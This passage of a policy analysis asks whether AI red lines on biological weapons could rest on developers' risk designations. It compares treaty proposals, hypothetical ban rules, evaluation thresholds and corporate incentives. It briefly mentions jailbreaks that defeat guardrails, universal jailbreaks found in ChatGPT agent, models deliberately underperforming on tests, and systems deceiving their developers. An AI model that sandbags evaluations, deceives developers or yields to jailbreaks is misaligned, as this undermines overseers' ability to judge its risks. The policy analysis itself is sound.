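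The more serious objection is that an outside body would have the same incomplete evidence as the companies, with high scores but a lack of trials. It might well be more cautious than they are, because people would blame it for clearing a model that someone later used in an attack, while hardly anyone would notice a needless designation. Independence could therefore make designation inflation worse, unless the body also had to account for the harm done by false alarms.

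Starting with the evidence and leaving the decisions for later would therefore help. An outside organisation could hold the shared tests, score every model the same way and keep a laboratory and a trial protocol ready. Much of the delay in the Active Site trial came before any novice began lab work, and a permanent team would not have to repeat that preparation for each new model.

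## Would a red line based on designations single out dangerous systems?

People who call for AI red lines mostly describe an outcome they want to prevent, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. They say much less about how to identify the systems that cause it. Company designations could be used to identify them, but none of the best-known proposals would prohibit a model because its developer had designated it.

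### What the proposals would prohibit

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a campaign by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One of their examples would ban deploying any system that would "facilitate" work on weapons of mass destruction or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

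The example sets no minimum amount of help, so a model that explains undergraduate microbiology well might count as facilitating. The organisers call it an illustration and leave the exact definitions to scientists and diplomats.

They think frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have started to put red lines into practice, but that the definitions would need to be stronger and more alike. They also cite the companies' assessments of biological misuse, which they summarise as "medium" for Anthropic and "high" for OpenAI, as a reason to act quickly. This uses designations as evidence that the danger is close, rather than to decide which models to ban.

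The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a more careful wording. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written in Beijing, proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. Unlike the companies' thresholds, the wording doesn't specify which actors it means or what baseline the increase is measured against. It also covers only the design of a weapon, so help with producing a known one would have to fall under a separate clause about violating the two conventions.

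Six months later, in Venice, the scientists added a level below the red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduces "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that suggest a model may cross a red line or come close to it. The developer of a model above such a threshold would have to submit a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. The signatories present this as a way to build on the companies' voluntary policies. Early-warning thresholds are very similar to the thresholds behind today's designations, and a model that crossed one would face scrutiny rather than a ban.

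The July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai matters less for biology. It produced a statement that aisafetychina's *Special Edition* calls the "Shanghai Consensus". According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the scientists asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, but were mainly concerned with systems that deceive their developers.

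The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives companies the largest role. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company can base its thresholds on a model's abilities, its safeguards, how people will use it or an estimate of risk, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. A company can therefore develop and deploy a designated model without breaking the commitments if the safeguards are good enough. The original signatories include six of the nine developers in the earlier table of models, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

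This promise is conditional, but it is easily mistaken for a ban. The UK government reserved the outright refusal to develop or deploy a model for "the most extreme circumstances". The next day, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, left out the safeguards when she described the companies' task as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". In the same announcement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds, including one for meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons.

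A closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025 produced the suggestion closest to enforcing the companies' own frameworks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that participants, discussing loss of control over AI, wanted regulators to measure whether companies keep their existing commitments. For OpenAI's High threshold, regulators would have to check the safeguards, because OpenAI has never promised to withhold a High model with adequate safeguards.

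For weapons, the participants discussed a ban on outputs, under which AI systems would be "strictly forbidden" from giving answers that could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the ban were taken literally, one successful jailbreak would breach it. Participants acknowledged elsewhere that no guardrail can be completely jailbreak-proof, so nearly every capable model would eventually break this rule.

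### Five ways to use designations

A drafter could base a red line on designations, or on a similar substitute, in several ways. The table shows the result of applying five hypothetical rules to the 36 models counted earlier, as if each had been in force throughout.

| What the red line prohibits | Models caught | Models that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing any designated model | 22: 16 from OpenAI and 6 from Anthropic | 14, including all of Google's and all six open-weight models |
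| Releasing a designated model without specified safeguards | Between 0 and 22, depending on the safeguards required | The same 14, plus every designated model that complies |
| Releasing a model with a confirmed designation | 2 to 4, all from OpenAI | At least 32 |
| Releasing a model at the next biological tier | None | All 36 |
| Releasing a model that fails a common outside test | Unknown, because nobody has tested all 36 in the same way | Unknown |

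Google's Deep Think is among the systems that a ban on designated models would not cover, because Google withdrew its designation. The ban would have covered Deep Think for its first three months.

### Banning every designated model

A ban on every designated model would be the easiest to enforce, since an adjudicator would only have to read the developer's statement. But companies usually publish a designation on the day they release the model, so they would have to publish it earlier for the ban to prevent the release.

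The rule would do badly at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. It would prohibit GPT-5, which OpenAI designated mainly to prepare for its successors, and GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench. It would allow Grok 4.1, even though xAI had reported that Grok 4 beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It would prohibit most products from the two companies that designate their models and none from developers that make no designations.

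A developer could dispute a breach by arguing that "treating" a model as High is a decision about safeguards, not a finding about the model. It could also withdraw the designation, as Google did for Deep Think based on an unpublished analysis. This would let the developer lift its own ban unless an adjudicator could reject the withdrawal. Someone would then have to examine the evidence, and the rule would no longer be simple to enforce.

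### Banning designated models without safeguards

A ban on releasing designated models without specified safeguards would be closest to what the companies already promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, commits it not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level.

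Any dispute would then be about the safeguards. An adjudicator would need a list of required measures, access to the product as customers use it, and a standard for passing. Each of these is hard to write:

- If the list required classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra would comply but GPT-5.6 Luna apparently would not, since OpenAI lists no such classifiers for it. OpenAI would answer that Luna is less capable and needs less.
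- If the list required a high refusal rate, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would breach the rule. OpenAI relies more on controlling who can use that model, and OpenAI counts trusted access as a legitimate kind of safeguard alongside refusals and monitoring.
- If the rule allowed no universal jailbreaks, early versions of ChatGPT agent would have failed seven times over. OpenAI says it fixed them all, but nobody can prove that no eighth attack existed.

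The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A regulator would have to choose that level. It would probably also have to give developers time to fix new weaknesses, because people keep discovering jailbreaks after release. A safety standard with inspections and repairs could work well, but it isn't much like an unconditional prohibition.

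The rule would also do nothing about the 14 undesignated models.

### Banning confirmed designations

Restricting the ban to confirmed designations would make the outcome depend on each company's wording, although it looks fairer because it would remove the precautionary cases. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the High threshold, so the rule would catch both. It might also catch GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes in both firm and precautionary terms. Anthropic's six designated models appear to escape, because the company has not claimed to have shown that they meet the threshold.

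Nothing suggests that these two to four models are much more dangerous than the rest. SecureBio found no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI made its wording firmer without a new uplift trial.

To confirm the developer's finding independently, an adjudicator would need evidence that novices can do more with the model than with the tools of 2021. No such evidence exists for the models of 2026. OpenAI already writes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. It could therefore easily defend itself by saying that "meets" was shorthand for "not ruled out", and that might well be true. Future system cards would presumably avoid the word.

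### Banning the next tier

A ban at the next tier would catch no model in the table, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have placed a model in its upper biological tier. That isn't a defect in itself, since governments would ideally agree on a red line before anyone crosses it and would find it easier to give up a product that doesn't exist yet. The tier is also much closer to what campaigners fear. OpenAI's version covers new threats that could kill millions of people, and the Global Call's organisers quote OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical as their example of a company rule.

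However, the companies can still change the definition. Anthropic narrowed its upper tier about two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, which it placed just below that tier. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical. A treaty that referred only to "Critical" would change whenever OpenAI changed its definition. Copying the 2025 wording into the treaty would prevent this, but diplomats would then have to revise the wording themselves if it turned out to be wrong.

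An adjudicator would need evidence that the model can either help an expert create a new threat or complete the whole process by itself. Without a safe, direct test of the first ability, the developer could reasonably argue that good results on harmless substitutes prove little.

Most cases would probably depend on who bears the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so precautionary designations can spread to the upper tier too. Under the burden of proof that the scientists proposed in Beijing, being unable to rule out Critical biological capability would be enough to block a model. If the regulator had to prove the danger, a model could remain legal while the tests were inconclusive.

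OpenAI's handling of cyber risk also shows that current practice is far from a ban. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks and released the model that month. A red line at that tier would have prevented the release.

### Banning models that fail an outside test

Of the five options, only an outside test could catch a model whose developer makes no statement about it. A model would fail the test if it showed dangerous abilities beyond what the rule allows. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop standard audits and check compliance. Participants in The Future Society's meeting strongly agreed that independent testing before release should be mandatory.

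The limit the body sets would determine which models fail. If it used the Virology Capabilities Test and set the limit at the experts' average of 22.1%, all three GPT-6 models would fail, but so would Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered below its threshold in 2025. If the limit were 60%, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would pass. Astra would pass with the 55.8% it scored on its raw answers, but fail with the 63.1% it gets if refusals count as correct.

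Even with an agreed method, which models are banned can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 50% and the test has 350 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points. Luna scored 49.1%, Sol 50.6% and Astra 55.8%. If the regulator has to show that a model is over the limit, it needs a score above about 55% and can ban only Astra. If the developer has to show that its model is under the limit, it needs a score below about 45%, and all three models fail.

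The adjudicator would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, questions that nobody has seen, and proof that the developer releases the same model it submitted. For that proof, the participants in The Future Society's meeting recommended cryptographic commitments, in which a developer makes a tamper-proof record of its claims about a model before release. The record wouldn't reveal whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

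A developer whose model failed the test could blame leaked questions or unsuitable software. The developer's strongest argument would be that the test measures knowledge of virology, which is useful to vaccine researchers, and doesn't show that novices gain much from the model. A laboratory trial could measure how much novices gain, but judging by past trials it would take more than a year. The body would have to choose between a quick test that doesn't measure this and a trial that would delay every release.

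### Models that anyone can download

Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards. A rule that requires lasting safeguards on designated models would therefore effectively ban designated open-weight models, whether or not its drafters intended to.

None of the six open-weight models in the table has a designation, so the first four rules would allow all of them. That is defensible for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI tested a version of the larger model that it had deliberately made more dangerous and found it below High. The developers of the other four (Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) did not say at release whether the models reached a biological threshold. The rules would give such developers good reason to stay silent, because a developer that tested honestly and could not rule out the threshold would have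 to keep the weights private, while one that ran no tests could publish them.

The timing of a decision also matters much more for an open-weight model, because a regulator can fine the developer but can't recall the copies. The model may become more capable after release. Suppose it scores 45 on a test with a limit of 50, and a year later a stranger's extra training raises the score to 55. The developer complied at release, the stranger may be impossible to find, and nobody can enforce the limit against the copies already in use.

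A workable rule would have to be based on the most dangerous version of a model that a capable attacker could produce, with a margin for later improvements, and the assessment would have to happen before the weights become public. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers part of this. Under it, releasing the weights of an existing model can lead OpenAI to reopen its assessment, and OpenAI says that testing should include extra training if it plans to release the weights. An outside body could do the same for every developer. It could test public weights without anyone's cooperation, but it would need the developer's cooperation to test them before release.

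### How a ban would change the designations

The five rules so far rely on companies continuing to designate models as they do now, which is unlikely. When a designation requires only safeguards, a company that already has them loses little by making it. If the same designation meant a ban, the company would lose everything the model could earn, and under most of these rules it would still decide whether to designate the model.

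A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous, $L$ the company's loss if it fails to designate a dangerous model, and $c$ the cost of designating it. A company that cares only about money will designate the model when:

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose $L$ is $2 billion, mostly from lawsuits and lost customers. The company has ten models, whose chances of being dangerous are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. On average, five of the ten will be dangerous.

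| What a designation requires | Cost to the company | Designates if the chance exceeds | Models designated | Dangerous models left undesignated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending existing safeguards | $5 million | 0.25% | 10 | 0 |
| Giving up a minor product | $1 billion | 50% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Giving up a flagship | $3 billion | Never | 0 | 5 |

In the first row, the company designates all ten models, including about five harmless ones. In the last row, it designates none, even though about five are dangerous. The models and the evidence are the same in both rows, so the ban alone turns over-designation into under-designation.

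People might keep the safeguards, as they did when Google withdrew its alert, but they would lose the warning and any duty that depends on it.

A government could penalize companies that fail to designate a dangerous model. An $8 billion fine would raise $L$ to $10 billion, and the company would then designate a flagship if the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 30%. But this works only if the government can prove that the company should have designated the model. If the company thinks the government has a one-in-ten chance of proving this, the fine adds only $0.8 billion to its expected loss, and the company still never designates its flagship. Proof would be difficult because the current thresholds are so vague.

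Companies don't care only about money, and many of their staff would object to hiding a danger. Financial pressure could still affect decisions that nobody regards as dishonest, such as how hard to push a model during testing, whether to pay for a trial that might produce bad news, or how to interpret a score near the limit.

No binding ban appears to depend on a designation yet, so the historical evidence is indirect. OpenAI once had a rule that resembled one. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it replaced this with a rule that allows the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High and released it. (The original rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI might have been able to release the agent under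 that rule too.)

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion under the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category, one level away from the old limit. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and needs solutions from society more broadly. That may be right, and there is no evidence that OpenAI acted to avoid the limit. But a company facing a legal ban would have a much stronger motive to drop a category that was about to restrict its models.

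In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google "sharpened" its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. In April 2026, Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. Both changes fit the incentives to define levels narrowly when they carry heavy consequences and broadly when they carry light ones, but a sensible designer would make the same choices.

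OpenAI's decision on Astra's cyber abilities, however, is evidence that a company will sometimes make a designation that sets it back a lot. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, even though its framework requires it to halt development at that level until adequate safeguards exist. But the setback was a delay, and OpenAI could expect to sell the model soon afterwards.

If developers had to prove that a model was safe before it could be legal, as the scientists proposed in Beijing, they would have much less reason to withhold a designation. But nobody can yet show convincingly that novices gain little from the best models, so a strict burden of proof would ban many harmless models along with the dangerous ones. This would repeat the problem of over-designation, with much more serious consequences.

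### A duty to test, report and protect

A broad category makes much more sense if it triggers duties. Aviation regulators examine every new type of airliner without implying that most of them are unsafe. Similarly, a government could require every developer of a very capable model to test it for biological risks, report the results and apply suitable safeguards. It wouldn't matter if the category included nearly all frontier models, as long as it included the dangerous ones. Including a harmless model would lead to some extra testing and needless refusals.

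Duties would also encourage honesty more than a ban would. A developer that reported a worrying result would have to do more work but could still release the model if the safeguards were good enough, so it would have less reason to avoid looking for such results.

Existing law partly works this way. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the upper two closely follow its High and Critical thresholds. The tier helps determine how much protection a model needs, and the risk that remains after safeguards determines whether OpenAI may release it. The company must also document why it considers that risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine the justification. An inspector could check such a document much more easily than a claim that a model is "High".

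Governments have also recently been moving towards duties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that on 9 November the French presidency announced a joint text on independent assessments and better incident reporting. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and a public directory would contain non-sensitive test results. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties. On this account, the text is far weaker than the enforceable agreement the Global Call wanted by the end of the year, and it doesn't prohibit any class of model.

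The best argument against using the same broad category as a prohibition is that a precautionary designation expresses uncertainty, while a red line is for something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A company that cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold is admitting that it doesn't know how dangerous the model is, and it may have good safeguards in case the model is dangerous. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate and take care, but not to conclude that no safeguard could ever be enough.

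A ban could even increase the danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to withdraw their 22 designated models, many of their users would move to the 14 that remained. Six of those have safeguards that anyone can remove, and several come from developers that have published no biological assessment of them. An attacker might switch from a model monitored for misuse to a slightly less capable one that isn't monitored. Biologists would also lose access to the more capable models.

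Supporters of a prohibition reply that a company can satisfy a reporting duty with paperwork and, because it wants to sell the model, can persuade itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model could still be used in a biological attack even if the company had filed its reports on time. This is a good argument for having some prohibition, but the prohibition doesn't have to cover the same models as the duties.

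The scientists who met in Venice proposed one way to separate an early-warning threshold from a ban. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to submit a safety case, and the model could not go ahead if independent experts rejected the case. The threshold could then be broad and cautious without making the ban equally broad. If experts reviewed 22 models and refused one, the refusal would single out that model, which the designation had not done. The experts would still need better evidence of uplift than anyone has now, but they could consider safeguards, customers and the release of weights, which a yes-or-no threshold cannot reflect.

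The trigger for the review should be something the developer can't choose. The scientists in Beijing suggested that governments register models above certain levels of computing power or capability, and the legal rules that OpenAI's governance framework follows already use thresholds for computing power. With a threshold for computing power, a developer that never tests for biological risk would face the same review as one that does, and a developer couldn't avoid review by changing "meets" to "not ruled out". Computing power is a crude guide to danger, though. The Future Society notes that more efficient methods may let developers build capable models with much less of it. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the threshold.
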